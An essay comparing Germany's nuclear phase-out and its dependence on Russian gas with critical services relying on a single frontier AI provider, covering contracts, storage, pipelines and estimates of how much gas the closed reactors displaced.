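# Germany's Nuclear Phase-out and Russian Gas as a Precedent for Relying on One AI Provider

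## What were Germany's nuclear phase-out and its Russian gas dependence, and why compare them with AI?

Germany's nuclear phase-out closed all the country's nuclear reactors under a timetable that parliament first wrote into law in 2002 and sped up in 2011. The last three reactors shut down on 15 April 2023. The phase-out was part of the *Energiewende*, Germany's long-term policy of moving its energy supply from fossil fuels and nuclear power to renewables. By 2020 Germany was also buying more than half of its natural gas from Russia, which cut off deliveries in the summer of 2022, some months after invading Ukraine.

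In the strongest version of the comparison with artificial intelligence, Germany gave up a domestic source of energy and one foreign supplier, Russia, filled the gap. When the two countries fell out, Russia used its position as leverage, and Germany had no quick way to replace the lost gas. The same story seems to fit a ministry or company that has built its work on one frontier AI provider, meaning a company that develops and sells access to AI models at or near the highest capability available. The comparison became more vivid in June 2026, when the American developer Anthropic withdrew two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from all customers after a US export-control directive.

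The comparison predates that suspension. AI Now Institute's *European Digital Independence* (2024) warned that Europe might trade its past dependence on oil and gas for a new one on digital infrastructure and raw materials. *The Transatlantic Tech Clash*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likens the fear that governments will use digital services as leverage to what Russia did with gas. Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026) quotes European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen on the danger of depending on others for "the technologies that keep our hospitals running". The Commission had published its plan for European chips, cloud computing and AI on 3 June, nine days before the directive. Hospitals and power grids are critical services, meaning that an interruption quickly harms many people. Whether the German case is a sound guide for the people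 who run them depends on what happened in Germany, and the popular account leaves a lot out.

### The phase-out, 2000 to 2023

On 14 June 2000, Gerhard Schröder's coalition government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the power utilities to phase out nuclear generation. According to the European Nuclear Society's *Consensus on nuclear power*, the essential points went into an act of 22 April 2002. The act banned new nuclear power stations but set no closing dates for existing ones. Instead, it limited how much more electricity each reactor could generate, based on an average operating life of 32 years, and required the reactor to close once it reached that limit. Stade closed in 2003 and Obrigheim in 2005. Under these limits, the last reactor would have closed in the early 2020s.

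Angela Merkel's coalition of conservatives and liberals postponed the nuclear phase-out in 2010 but did not cancel it. Its energy concept of that September described nuclear power as a "bridging technology" on the way to renewables. In December, an amendment to the 2002 phase-out law raised the amount of electricity the reactors were allowed to generate, which gave them about twelve more years on average. *The nuclear phase-out in Germany*, a history by BASE, the federal office for nuclear waste safety, stresses that the amendment left the rest of the law unchanged, including the ban on new stations.

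The extension lasted eight months. On 11 March 2011 the Fukushima disaster began in Japan. Three days later the German government announced a three-month moratorium and a safety review of every nuclear station, and the seven oldest reactors then running, all started up by 1980, went off the grid. An eighth, Krümmel, was already idle. An ethics commission advised that Germany could give up nuclear power within a decade, and on 30 June the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, voted to do so. The amended law of 6 August cancelled the extension, restored the electricity quantities set in 2002 and withdrew permission for those eight of Germany's seventeen reactors to generate power. The other nine were to close by the end of 2022.

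Six of the nine reactors had closed by the end of 2021, leaving Isar 2, Emsland and Neckarwestheim 2. Russian pipeline gas had stopped by the start of their last scheduled winter, and in November 2022 the Bundestag let them run on their existing fuel until 15 April 2023. Germany therefore closed its last reactors more than seven months after losing its main gas supplier, so events did not follow a simple sequence of closing the reactors, turning to gas and then losing the gas.

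### What Germany ran on in 2021

The figures below are for the last full year before the cut-off, which best shows what was at stake. They come from *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023), a study of how Germany coped without Russian gas.

| Source of energy | Primary energy, TWh | Share of total, % | Russia's share of that source, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | 1,077 | 31.8 | 34 |
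| Natural gas | 905 | 26.7 | 55 (in 2020) |
| Coal | 606 | 17.9 | 26 |
| Renewables | 545 | 16.1 | 0 |
| Nuclear | 209 | 6.2 | 0 |
| Others | 45 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Total | 3,387 | 100 | 30 |

Russia's share of the gas had already begun to fall in 2021. Other statistics differ from the table by a few tenths of a percentage point because statisticians revise early estimates. Buttermann (2022), in *Energieverbrauch in Deutschland im Jahr 2021*, put gas at 26.8% and nuclear power at 6.1%, while *Energieverbrauch in Deutschland im Jahr 2022* (2023), from AG Energiebilanzen, the group that compiles the national energy balance, gives 26.6% for gas. These differences don't affect the argument.

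What the table counts makes a bigger difference. Primary energy is the energy in fuels and other sources as they enter the economy, before power stations and refineries convert them into usable forms. Nuclear power supplied 6.2% of Germany's primary energy in 2021 but 13.3% of its electricity. Most primary energy never becomes electricity, since it moves cars, heats homes and fires industrial furnaces, so any source used only for electricity looks smaller in the primary figures.

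Statisticians count a reactor's primary energy as the heat it produces, which is about three times the electricity it supplies, so the 209 TWh (terawatt-hours, or billions of kilowatt-hours) in the table represent roughly 70 TWh of electricity. They count a terawatt-hour of electricity from a wind farm as one terawatt-hour of primary energy, and the same electricity from a modern gas-fired station as a little under two. An estimate of how much gas the closed reactors could have saved therefore has to start from their electricity output, and then consider how much of the gas went to power stations, since a reactor does not heat a house that has a gas boiler.

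Germany routinely bought energy abroad. AG Energiebilanzen's *Energieflussbild der Bundesrepublik Deutschland 2021* (2023), a chart of the country's energy flows, shows imports about three and a half times as large as domestic production. Gas was different because so much of it came from one seller and because it was hard to get elsewhere.

### How an AI model reaches a hospital or a ministry

A hospital might use software to draft discharge letters from doctors' notes. The doctor sees only this application, which the hospital has probably bought from a specialist software firm. When she presses a button, the application sends the notes and some instructions through an API, the interface that connects customers' software to a model on the provider's computers. The model writes the letter, which returns through the API and appears on the doctor's screen a few seconds later. Running a trained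 model to get answers is called inference, and it is separate from the training that produced the model.

Several companies may be involved in running the service behind that button. The provider trained the model and usually keeps its parameters, the numbers that training produced, to itself. The computers often belong to a cloud company that rents out data centres, and some cloud companies resell access to the provider's models under their own contracts. A ministry that uses AI to sort permit applications depends on a similar chain of companies, perhaps including a consultancy. The service stops if any link in the chain fails or if someone with authority over a link decides to stop it.

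The buyer may not know who all these companies are. German households were in much the same position in 2021, since they bought gas from a local utility and not from Gazprom, the Russian state-controlled exporter. In Europe, the chain is also likely to include an American company. CSIS notes that when two European companies do business with each other, it is highly likely that at least one of them runs on American-owned infrastructure.

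Running an AI service on computers closer to its users does not remove the risk of a cut-off. *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), a note from the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body in Paris, separates computing power, models and applications. It warns that hosting data and computing power on French soil would not prevent a "kill switch", a remote suspension of the service, if the service itself is American. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own or rented computers, reduces this risk more. If the hospital uses one, it holds a copy that nobody can recall. But as Dubach points out in *Krugman, Fable 5, and Europe in Decline?*, the hardware, cloud services and updates remain hard to replace in a cut-off.

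### Three measures of dependence

"Depend" may mean quite different things when we say that Germany depended on Russia and that a hospital depends on an AI provider. We can compare the cases by the supplier's share, how replaceable the supply is, and how long replacement takes.

A supplier's share depends on the total it is measured against. Russia supplied 55% of Germany's gas and 30% of its primary energy, while Russian gas alone came to about 15% of primary energy (55% of gas's 26.7% share). If gas users cannot switch to something else, the 55% is the relevant figure. The usual statistic for AI, a provider's market share, is a poor measure of how much any single user depends on that provider. A provider with a tenth of the market may handle every request that a particular hospital sends. The useful measure is the share of a given critical service's work that passes through one provider,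 including work that reaches it through intermediaries.

Replaceability depends on whether a buyer can get the same thing from another supplier, and whether it can use something different, or less. Moll and colleagues explain that switching suppliers was considerably harder for gas than for Russian oil or coal, because German gas imports came by pipeline and the country had no terminal for liquefied gas, which travels by ship. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, where zero means not at all. This number can be lower for a single plant than for the whole economy. A glass furnace may have no alternative to gas, while the economy around it can import glass. Similarly, one hospital's software might work with only one AI model, while other hospitals in the health system use different software or staff can still write the letters by hand.

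Replacement time is part of replaceability but should be measured separately, because most things can be replaced eventually. A glassmaker probably cannot switch a furnace from gas to oil overnight but could do so given time, and Moll and colleagues report that this happened. The general rule that substitution gets easier the longer people have to adjust is called the Le Chatelier principle. Replacement time has to be compared with how long the user can wait. German gas demand is about three times higher in winter than in summer, so a cut-off in April leaves months for adjustment that a cut-off in January would not. The time users can wait varies much more with AI. A ministry digitising old files can wait for weeks, but an emergency department that relies on a model to rank incoming patients might have minutes.

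### What the precedent claims

Comparing Germany's dependence on Russian gas with reliance on one AI provider involves three separate claims. The first is that Germany's policy of closing its reactors made it dependent on Russian gas. The second is that this dependence exposed the country to serious harm. The third is that AI services resemble gas in the ways that made the gas dangerous. Any of these claims can be false while the others are true, and they do not support the same advice.

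The claim that the phase-out increased Germany's dependence on Russian gas needs a baseline, which people who make the claim seldom give. Compared with the extension of December 2010, the 2011 reversal cut the average reactor's operation by about twelve years. Compared with the 2002 law, it barely changed the final date, though eight reactors closed sooner than they would have. If the alternative is a Germany that never agreed to leave nuclear power, every closure counts, starting with Stade in 2003. The claim also requires evidence that gas, and Russian gas in particular, replaced the reactors. If it did not, the case offers no lesson about governments that shut off their own alternatives. It would still support the warning about relying on one supplier, which applies however the reliance came about.

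Dependence on one supplier is dangerous both because a cut-off does damage and because the prospect of one puts pressure on the customer. Moll and colleagues recount that in the spring of 2022 the German government, afraid of an economic catastrophe, went on importing Russian gas, and that many observers thought it softer on Russia as a result. Even if ending a dependence turns out to do less economic damage than people feared, the fear may have influenced policy for months. Assessing reliance on an AI provider therefore means asking what a government or company would refrain from doing for fear of losing the service, as well as counting the hours it was down.

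Opinion divides most sharply over whether dependence on AI resembles dependence on Russian gas. Ballesteros and Lundblad (2026), in *Keeping Europe's Technological Choices Open*, write of access to frontier AI becoming a "geopolitical switch". Sigl-Glöckner, Görlich and Marx (2026), in *Europe's AI Strategy*, published six days after the directive of 12 June, reply that Europe is worrying about the wrong scenario, since the American laboratories' business model depends on European customers. They want Europe to focus on spreading the use of AI and on its strengths in chip-making equipment. Their point about the business model is fair as far as the companies go. But Gazprom also earned a great deal in Europe, and the decision to stop the gas was political. The June 2026 directive also came from a government, not from the company that stood to lose the sales.

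## How did Germany come to buy more than half its gas from one supplier?

West Germany began buying Soviet gas partly to rely less on other fuels and other sellers. Bavaria, which raised the idea in the 1960s, wanted an alternative to coal from northern Germany. Gas could also replace some of the oil bought from OPEC, the exporters' cartel, and Soviet gas was cheaper than Dutch gas.

The two fullest accounts of what followed come from opposite sides of the debate. Bros, Mitrova and Westphal, who hoped to preserve the trade, wrote *German-Russian Gas Relations* (2017) with funding from the German Foreign Office. OSW, a Polish state research institute, published *A dangerous dependence on Russia* on the eve of the 2022 invasion. Poland had opposed the trade's expansion for years. The accounts agree on most of the facts but differ over what Germany should have concluded from them.

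### Gas for pipes

On 1 February 1970, the Soviet Union agreed in Essen to sell gas to Ruhrgas, West Germany's leading gas importer, in what became known as the gas-for-pipes deal. According to Gazprom's *40 years in the German market*, the Soviet Union promised 3 billion cubic metres (bcm) a year (1 bcm holds roughly 10 TWh). The Insider's *Atom vs. barrel* gives the total as at least 52.5 bcm over twenty years. In return, the Soviet Union received 1.2 million tonnes of steel pipe from the manufacturer Mannesmann and a loan of 1.2 billion marks. East Germany began receiving Soviet gas in May 1973, and Ruhrgas received its first delivery that October.

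The deal also served Chancellor Willy Brandt's *Ostpolitik*, his policy of easing relations with the communist states to the east. Washington was wary. The Kennedy administration had earlier pushed an embargo on pipe exports to the Soviet Union through NATO, according to the German broadcaster DW, and in 1970 Henry Kissinger wondered in a note to President Nixon whether Brandt could control what he had started. The head of the economics ministry's gas department insisted in confidential talks with NATO allies that West Germany would never get even 10% of its gas from the Soviets, according to The Insider. Within about a decade of the first deliveries, annual supplies had grown from 1.1 bcm to more than 15 bcm. That is a sixth of what the larger, reunited Germany burned in the late 2010s, so the Soviet share of West Germany's gas had already passed 10%.

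As a partial safeguard, West German gas companies expanded their underground storage, filling it in summer and drawing on it in winter, when the Soviet Union needed more gas for itself. By 1990 the sites could hold 8 bcm. Meanwhile, Soviet gas kept arriving. Drawing on West German government archives, Bösch found in *Energiediplomatie* that the energy link kept the two countries cooperating even in political crises such as that of 1980–81. German politicians of all parties came to regard Moscow as a reliable supplier, and for the next thirty years they had little reason to change their minds.

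### Contracts, prices and pipelines

A gas pipeline is expensive to build and can serve only the customers it reaches, so both seller and buyer want a long-term commitment. Ruhrgas and its Soviet counterpart signed contracts lasting 20 to 30 years, which required the buyer to pay for 75 to 85% of the agreed quantity whether or not it took the gas. An importer that had contracted for 10 bcm a year at 80% therefore owed the price of 8 bcm even if its customers wanted only 6.

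Under these "take-or-pay" contracts, the importer bore the risk of not finding customers and the producer bore the risk of a fall in price. The gas price followed the price of oil. Importers worked out what a household or factory would pay for a competing fuel such as heating oil, set the gas price slightly below that, and subtracted the cost of transport to get the price at the border. Customers therefore always had a reason to switch to gas, and the Soviet Union earned about as much as it could without losing them.

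The formula stopped suiting the importers around 2009. American shale production and new shipments of liquefied gas had pushed open-market prices down to half the contract price at the German border. Importers committed to buying oil-linked gas for decades now had to compete with rivals who paid the lower price. They renegotiated instead of leaving, and Gazprom granted rebates and adapted its formulas, mainly between 2009 and 2012. Low prices therefore explain the start of the relationship better than some of its later years. The contracts also helped keep German buyers in place. Westphal (2020) calculated in *German–Russian gas relations in face of the energy transition* that even the minimum quantities guaranteed Russia nearly 40 bcm of annual sales to Germany beyond 2030. The whole German market was about 90 bcm.

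New pipelines linked Germany more directly to Russian gas. After the Soviet Union broke up, Russian gas had to cross independent states to reach Germany, and Gazprom wanted to bypass Ukraine because the two argued over prices and transit fees. The Yamal pipeline through Belarus and Poland opened in 1999. In 2005 Chancellor Gerhard Schröder and President Vladimir Putin attended the signing of the agreement for Nord Stream 1, which runs 1,224 kilometres under the Baltic from Vyborg to the German coast near Greifswald and crosses no other country's land. Gazprom held 51% of the company that built it, and two German firms, Wintershall and E.ON Ruhrgas, at first shared the rest. Its two lines began carrying gas in 2011 and 2012. Together they could deliver 55 bcm a year, equal to more than half of German consumption, although some of the gas went on to neighbouring countries.

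### Gazprom inside the German gas industry

Few Germans objected when Gazprom entered their gas market, partly because it was competing with a monopolist, Ruhrgas. In the early 1990s the chemicals company BASF no longer wanted to buy its gas through Ruhrgas. Its subsidiary Wintershall joined with Gazprom to build a rival pipeline network and set up a trading company, Wingas, to sell the gas. The partnership broke Ruhrgas's regional hold several years before the European Union tried to do so by law.

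German companies and Gazprom deepened their relationship through asset swaps. The German companies wanted shares in Siberian gas fields, and Gazprom wanted to own more of the business between the German border and the customer, where margins were better. In 2007 BASF acquired almost a quarter of the company operating the Yuzhno-Russkoye field, and Gazprom raised its stake in Wingas to one share short of half. In 2015 Wintershall received a stake in the Urengoy field in western Siberia, and Gazprom took control of the German gas storage sites at Rehden and Jemgum.

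Gazprom's most important acquisition was gas storage. According to OSW, the company came to control, wholly or partly, almost a quarter of Germany's storage capacity. The Rehden site alone could hold 4 bcm, about a sixth of the national total. Demand peaks in winter, so whoever decides how full the storage is in October has a large influence on whether the country has enough gas until March. Gas companies had built up these reserves in the 1970s and 1980s partly in case Soviet deliveries fell short, but now the supplier controlled a good part of them. German law did not require owners to fill their sites before winter, and in 2021 Gazprom left Rehden almost empty.

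Gazprom also held 49.98% of WIGA, whose subsidiaries operated almost 4,000 kilometres of German pipeline. This stake gave it less influence than the storage did, because EU rules adopted in 2009 required pipeline operators to work independently of companies that sold gas.

Those EU rules also changed the German state's role. It had no shares in the importing companies, and Westphal describes how it pulled back to writing and enforcing market rules. Private firms now decided how much gas to buy from Russia on commercial grounds, and the government trusted competition to keep the country supplied. Competition was healthy by the usual measures, and Bros and colleagues point out that most customers could choose among more than fifty suppliers. But a household that switched suppliers still got gas from the same three or four countries, and nobody in government was responsible for the mix of sources.

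### Counting Russia's share

Published figures for Russia's share of German gas in 2020 and 2021 range from under a third to two thirds. Most of the spread comes from gas that Germany passes on to its neighbours. In 2021, according to industry figures in OSW (2023), 1,673 TWh of gas entered Germany and 769 TWh left, so net imports were about 905 TWh.

The highest figure, two thirds, comes from *Energy policy in times of the Ukraine war*, which Herold, Mendelevitch and Pistner wrote for the Öko-Institut, a German environmental research institute. It divides about 570 TWh of Russian gas by 860 TWh of net imports in 2020. This method subtracts exports from the total but not from the Russian part, as if Germany kept all the Russian gas and exported only Norwegian and Dutch gas. The lowest figure, just under a third, comes from OE Digital's *How Dependent is Germany on Russian Gas?* It does not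 explain the number, but 570 TWh is about a third of the 1,673 TWh that crossed the border in 2021, so its total probably includes all the transit gas.

Moll and colleagues' 55% matches the import share that OSW takes from BP's statistics for 2020. If Russia's 570 TWh made up 55% of imports, the total was about 1,040 TWh, so BP apparently leaves out much of the transit. Moll and colleagues call the 55% a share of consumption, which is slightly too high because Germany produced around 5% of its own gas. "A little over half" is a fair description of Russia's share of the gas German users burned, and nobody can be more exact because gas from different countries mixes in the pipes.

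The same problem affects the trend over time. Bros and colleagues put Russia's share of German gas imports at 35% in 2016, which would mean it rose twenty points in four years. But they also report that Gazprom sold Germany 22% of its 261.5 bcm of exports that year, which is about 58 bcm, or 47% of the 121.8 bcm Germany imported. Herold and colleagues, who use one method throughout, put the share at around 50% on average in earlier years and two thirds in 2020. Russia's share did rise, but probably by less than the headline figures suggest.

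| Period | Soviet or Russian gas | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 1.1 bcm | Deliveries to West Germany |
| Early 1980s | Over 15 bcm | Deliveries to West Germany |
| Around 2010 | About a third | Share of imports; Norway and the Netherlands supplied similar amounts |
| 2016 | 35% | Share of imports, official statistics |
| 2016 | About 47% | Gazprom's sales to Germany, as a share of the same imports |
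| 2020 | 55% | Share of imports, BP |
| 2020 | About 66% | Share of net imports, Öko-Institut |

OSW attributes the shift in the 2010s mainly to falling deliveries from the Netherlands and the availability of Nord Stream 1 to replace them. Germany also closed nuclear plants in 2011, but whether this raised demand for gas is a separate question. Nord Stream 2, the second pair of pipelines under the Baltic, never went into service, so it contributed nothing to the 55% share.

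### Why Germany had no gas terminal

Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium and France built terminals where ships could unload liquefied gas. Companies had been proposing such terminals in Germany, Europe's largest gas consumer, since 2005, but had built none by 2022.

Germany had no terminal for importing liquefied gas, mostly for commercial reasons. A terminal would have had to compete with Russian pipeline gas that importers had already contracted to buy, and German companies could bring in some liquefied gas through Dutch and Belgian ports. The government offered neither money nor helpful regulation, and environmental groups opposed new fossil-fuel infrastructure. Two projects, at Brunsbüttel and Stade, were still being planned in early 2022. Together they would have handled 20 billion cubic metres a year, roughly a third of Russian deliveries, and neither could have opened before 2025.

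A terminal that mostly stands idle is a bad investment for a private company but may still be a good one for a country, as a fire station is. Germany left the decision to companies, which had no reason to pay for protection that would mostly benefit others. The government could have paid, but OSW (2023), in a retrospective on the break with Russia, argues that Berlin thought terminals unnecessary because it did not believe Moscow would ever stop deliveries.

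### The doctrine of mutual dependence

Berlin's belief was plausible on its face. Its supporters reasoned that Russia needed the money as much as Germany needed the gas. Germany was Gazprom's largest export market. Gas sales accounted for more than 5% of Russia's GDP in 2018, and export earnings helped to pay for cheap gas at home. Russia could not simply sell the gas to someone else, because its pipelines ran west and those planned for China were making slow progress. If Moscow cut Germany off, it would lose the income from those sales. The asset swaps were supposed to strengthen this restraint by giving each side property in the other's country.

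German policy also reflected a political hope that went back to Brandt's slogan of "change through rapprochement". In the 1990s this became "rapprochement through interdependence", the expectation that trade with Europe would gradually lead Russia to adopt European rules. Germans had some grounds for optimism, since Moscow had consented to reunification and the gas had kept flowing through the Cold War and the Soviet collapse. Schröder and others in his government went further and believed that Europe could be secure only by working with Russia.

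Russia's record of delivering gas to Germany was good but not perfect. In the early 1990s, when Gazprom and Wintershall were fighting for the east German market, supplies to the eastern company VNG fell as part of an effort to make it accept higher prices. Bros and colleagues note that this did not damage Russia's reputation in Germany, because people saw it as a business dispute. *Security of Gas Supply* (Westphal 2012) reported that reduced Russian deliveries caused shortfalls in south-western Germany during a severe cold spell in February 2012.

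A longer list of such incidents would not have settled much, because forty or fifty years of deliveries showed only that Moscow would honour its contracts when it wanted nothing from Germany worth more than the income. The doctrine also assumed that a cutoff would hurt both sides equally quickly. A state with financial reserves can do without a customer's payments for months, while a country short of gas in January can last only weeks. A seller as large as Gazprom can also withhold some of its gas and charge more for the rest, so a partial cut may cost it little.

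In 2020 Westphal wrote that since the 2000s the idea of interdependence had given way to one of asymmetrical dependence, and that Germany and Russia were no longer trying to keep their power in balance. After the cut-off, OSW concluded that Germany had needed Russia much more than Russia needed Germany, and that the Kremlin had been willing to give up profitable business for its political aims. The asset swaps did not restrain either side, as Germany nationalised Gazprom's German subsidiary and Russia took Wintershall Dea's holdings in Siberia.

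### The warnings

Russia and Ukraine had gas disputes in 2006 and 2009, and the second temporarily stopped the flow across Ukraine to the rest of Europe. Both disputes damaged trust in Russian gas across the EU, especially in the countries that had joined in 2004. In Germany, however, the disputes could be blamed on Ukraine. Westphal's 2012 paper, for example, describes Ukraine as having stopped supplies in 2009. On that view, the risk came from the transit country, and a pipeline straight from Russia would remove it.

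Poland and the Baltic states drew the opposite lesson. While Russian gas for Germany passed through its eastern neighbours, Russia could not easily cut them off without cutting off Germany too. A pipeline under the Baltic would let it cut off the neighbours alone. Poland's foreign minister even compared Nord Stream 1 to the Molotov–Ribbentrop pact of 1939, in which Hitler and Stalin divided eastern Europe between them. That comparison probably made it easier for Berlin to dismiss the other objections. In 2006, Robert Larsson of the Swedish Defence Research Agency gave a more sober warning, quoted by Bros and colleagues, that Russia's reliability depended on who was receiving the gas and in what circumstances, and that a severe political crisis would raise the risk of partial or short cut-offs.

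In 2014, Russia seized Crimea. The EU tested how its members would manage without Russian gas and made diversification a policy, but its sanctions did not cover the gas trade. The seizure was the clearest warning, yet some of the largest commitments came a year later, when German companies signed up for Nord Stream 2 and Wintershall handed over the storage sites. Poland's competition authority blocked the planned joint ownership of Nord Stream 2 in 2016, so the European companies instead lent the project up to half its cost. Poland also went to court over a connecting pipeline, and Denmark passed a law that would let it keep the new lines out of its waters. According to OSW, Berlin ignored objections from Ukraine, the Baltic states, the European Parliament, the European Commission and the United States, among others.

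The German government defended Nord Stream 2 as a commercial project that would lower costs and protect supplies from trouble in eastern Europe. OSW argues that existing routes already had enough capacity for any likely growth in imports, and that Russia's main purpose was to bypass Ukraine. The figures support OSW, and extra capacity did not diversify supply if the same company filled it. On 22 February 2022, the government froze approval of the pipeline, which was finished but not yet certified.

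### Lobbying, and the politicians' reply

Companies that earned money from Russian gas pressed for more of it. OSW names Uniper, the successor to Ruhrgas's gas business, and Wintershall Dea as both the largest beneficiaries and the strongest advocates of the gas alliance with Russia. The companies also knew more about the gas market than the officials who were supposed to oversee them, because those officials had long relied on the industry for information. According to Moll and colleagues, a 2023 book by Bingener and Wehner attributes the dependence to a mixture of political-economy problems, industrial lobbying, naivety and outright corruption.

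Schröder is the obvious example of the last of these. He backed Nord Stream 1 in office and later sat on the board of the Russian state oil company Rosneft. But his career can't explain why later governments kept to the same course. The companies met little resistance, and the policy needed little corruption to continue, because it already had wide support. Industry wanted low prices and trade with Russia, which by one business lobby's estimate supported 300,000 German jobs. About three fifths of Germans told pollsters before the invasion that they supported launching Nord Stream 2.

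Angela Merkel, whose governments backed Nord Stream 2, and Olaf Scholz, who served in the last of them and succeeded her as chancellor, both defended the policy in June 2022. According to OSW, they stand by the principle of close cooperation with Russia but concede that it went too far, and that Germany should have done more to find other suppliers and above all to build terminals for liquefied gas. This concedes much of the critics' practical case, since Germany could have kept buying Russian gas at far less risk if it had had terminals and full storage. But it doesn't explain why the terminals were missing. Successive governments had treated the trade itself as the guarantee of supply, so they saw no reason to pay for another.

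## Did the nuclear phase-out cause the dependence on Russian gas?

West Germany was buying Soviet gas almost thirty years before parliament wrote the nuclear phase-out into law, so the phase-out did not start the dependence, though it may have deepened it. German reactors generated 133 TWh of electricity in 2010 and about half as much in 2021. If gas-fired power stations replaced the lost output by burning Russian gas, the popular view that the phase-out caused the dependence is at least partly right.

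Most of the gas Germany used, though, heated buildings and fueled industrial processes, and nuclear power cannot replace it for either use without a lot of new equipment.

### How much gas could reactors have replaced?

In spring 2022, Herold and colleagues estimated how much Russian gas nuclear power could have replaced. Their employer, the Öko-Institut, grew out of the anti-nuclear movement of the 1970s and has been critical of nuclear power ever since, so their figures need checking. They start from the 188 TWh of gas that Germany used to generate electricity, about 19% of its total gas use. Around 120 TWh of it went to combined heat and power plants, which also supply hot water for district heating or heat for factories. A reactor could replace the electricity from these plants but not the heat. That leaves about 70 TWh for plants that make only electricity, and in theory nuclear power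 could have replaced all of it. Herold and colleagues call this around 10% of Russian gas imports, but their own import figure of 570 TWh makes it 12%.

BDEW's *Kurzfristige Substitutions- und Einsparpotenziale Erdgas in Deutschland* (2022), a study by the energy industry's association, supports the arithmetic. It puts gas use for electricity generation at 187.8 TWh, of which 69 TWh went to electricity-only plants. The two calculations are not fully independent, because both use the same data from the Federal Statistical Office and the grid regulator, and Herold and colleagues compared their result with BDEW's. But BDEW represents the power companies and had no reason to play down what reactors could do.

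BDEW assumed more flexibility in the plants that also supply heat. It estimated that operators could run some of them on oil and shift others towards producing more heat and less electricity. On that basis, Germany could have saved about 95 of the 188 TWh, equal to a sixth of Russian imports. Some of that saving would have come from burning oil, which Germany could have done without keeping its reactors.

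The electricity-only gas plants generated about 31 TWh in 2020. By then the phase-out had removed roughly twice that much annual generation, so over a whole year the reactors Germany had in 2010 could have produced more than enough to replace them. The saving was limited because there was so little gas for reactors to replace. Even 70 TWh is a generous estimate of the saving, because many gas plants exist to start within minutes when the wind drops, and reactors are bad at that.

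Some estimates are much smaller. In a model of 2023 commissioned by BDEW, keeping the last three reactors running cuts gas-fired generation by only 3 TWh. Herold and colleagues convert this to 6 TWh of gas, assuming that gas plants turn half the fuel's energy into electricity. The modellers added the reactors only after removing all the gas-fired generation that Germany could do without and bringing coal plants back from reserve. Those steps had already cut gas-fired generation from 95 TWh to 58, leaving little to save. Energy Brainpool's *Gaseinsparung durch KKW-Verlängerung* (2022) gives a figure of up to 8.7 TWh for the same three reactors, or 1% of German gas use. Both studies estimate what an extension could do in an emergency, not the effect of having closed fourteen other reactors since 2011.

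### What replaced the lost electricity

Electricity markets call on power stations roughly in order of running cost, cheapest first, which the industry calls the merit order. Reactors cost little to run, so they come near the front. When one closes, the next plants in line generate more, and they may burn coal or gas depending on fuel prices that month.

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, made the most careful study of which plants generated more electricity as the reactors closed. The researchers concluded that coal and net electricity imports mostly replaced the lost nuclear output. The breakdown below comes from the January 2020 working paper, and the published figures may differ somewhat.

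In that paper, Jarvis and colleagues trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines the predictions of many decision trees, on the hourly output of each large German power plant from 2015 to 2017, about 4.5 million observations. The model learned to predict each plant's output from demand, weather, the plant's running cost and how much cheaper capacity was available elsewhere. They treated each border connection as another plant that produces electricity when Germany imports it. Then they ran the model twice over 2010 to 2017, once with the closures as they happened and once with the closed reactors still working at 80% of capacity on average. The difference between the two runs is their estimate of the phase-out's effect.

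| Source | Change caused by the phase-out, TWh a year, March 2011 to 2017 | Share of lost nuclear output, % |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | −53.2 | |
| Hard coal | +28.5 | 54 |
| Lignite (brown coal) | +6.1 | 11 |
| Net electricity imports | +10.2 | 19 |
| Gas | +8.3 | 16 |
| Oil | +0.4 | 1 |

Coal replaced about two thirds of the lost nuclear output and gas about a sixth, or 8.3 TWh. BDEW's figures imply that electricity-only gas plants are 46% efficient, so generating this much takes about 18 TWh of gas, 3% of what Russia delivered to Germany in 2020. The main harm Jarvis and colleagues found was deaths from coal plants' air pollution. These deaths account for most of the social cost, which the published version of their paper puts at €3 to €8 billion a year.

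The gas share is the least stable part of the result. A simpler comparison in the working paper covers the twelve months before and after the first closures. Nuclear output fell by about 5 GWh in an average hour and gas output rose by about 2 GWh, which suggests that gas replaced two fifths of the lost output. Jarvis and colleagues trust this estimate less because it attributes everything else that changed in March 2011 to the closures. But gas and coal plants cost about the same to run in 2011, and coal then became much cheaper until 2015, so gas may well have replaced a larger share early on. If gas had replaced two fifths throughout, the phase-out would have required about 46 TWh of gas a year, or 8% of Russian deliveries. The data also stop in 2017, by which time hard coal and gas plants cost the same to run again.

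Their baseline has the opposite effect. They assume that the closed reactors would have run through 2017, which fits the 2010 extension better than the 2002 law. Under the 2002 law, some of those reactors would have reached their limits anyway.

Other work mostly agrees that gas played a small part in replacing the reactors. *German nuclear policy reconsidered* (2011), a modelling study from the energy institute EWI in Cologne, had forecast that coal plants kept running longer and new gas plants would replace them. Kunz and Weigt's *Germany's Nuclear Phase Out* compared such forecasts with what happened from 2011 to 2013 and found modest effects, with a smaller export surplus and slightly more fossil and renewable generation. WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026) attributes 98% of the replacement up to 2023 to coal and only 2% to gas, and says gas's share has grown since. I would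 not rely on the 2%, because WePlanet campaigns for nuclear power and a high coal share strengthens its climate argument. But WePlanet at least has no wish to defend the phase-out.

The last closures followed the same pattern, at a time when gas was scarce. OSW reports that in 2022, after three reactors shut at the end of 2021, generation from hard coal rose by 20.3% and from lignite by 6%, while gas-fired generation fell by 13.9%. Clean Energy Wire's *Germany's nuclear exit one year after* (2024) reports that after the final three closed, Germany went from 21 TWh of net electricity exports to 22 TWh of net imports in 2023, although it had enough plants to cover its own demand.

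### The claim that it was a fifth

The largest estimate comes from Komanoff (2022), who calculated in *How Germany's 'No Nukes' Has Meant More Russian Gas (and German CO2)* that Russian gas imports in 2021 would have been a fifth lower if Germany had kept its reactors after Fukushima. Charles Komanoff is an American energy analyst who became known for documenting the cost overruns of US reactors, so he is not a typical advocate of nuclear power.

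Nuclear output fell by 67.7 TWh between 2010 and 2021. Komanoff assumes that gas replaced about two thirds of this, because gas plants are the ones that operators usually turn up and down, and then lowers the figure to 43 TWh, half of all gas-fired generation in 2021. He also assumes that most German gas plants are of an older, less efficient type, so generating 43 TWh of electricity takes about 113 TWh of gas. That is 19.5% of the 56.2 bcm Russia delivered in 2021.

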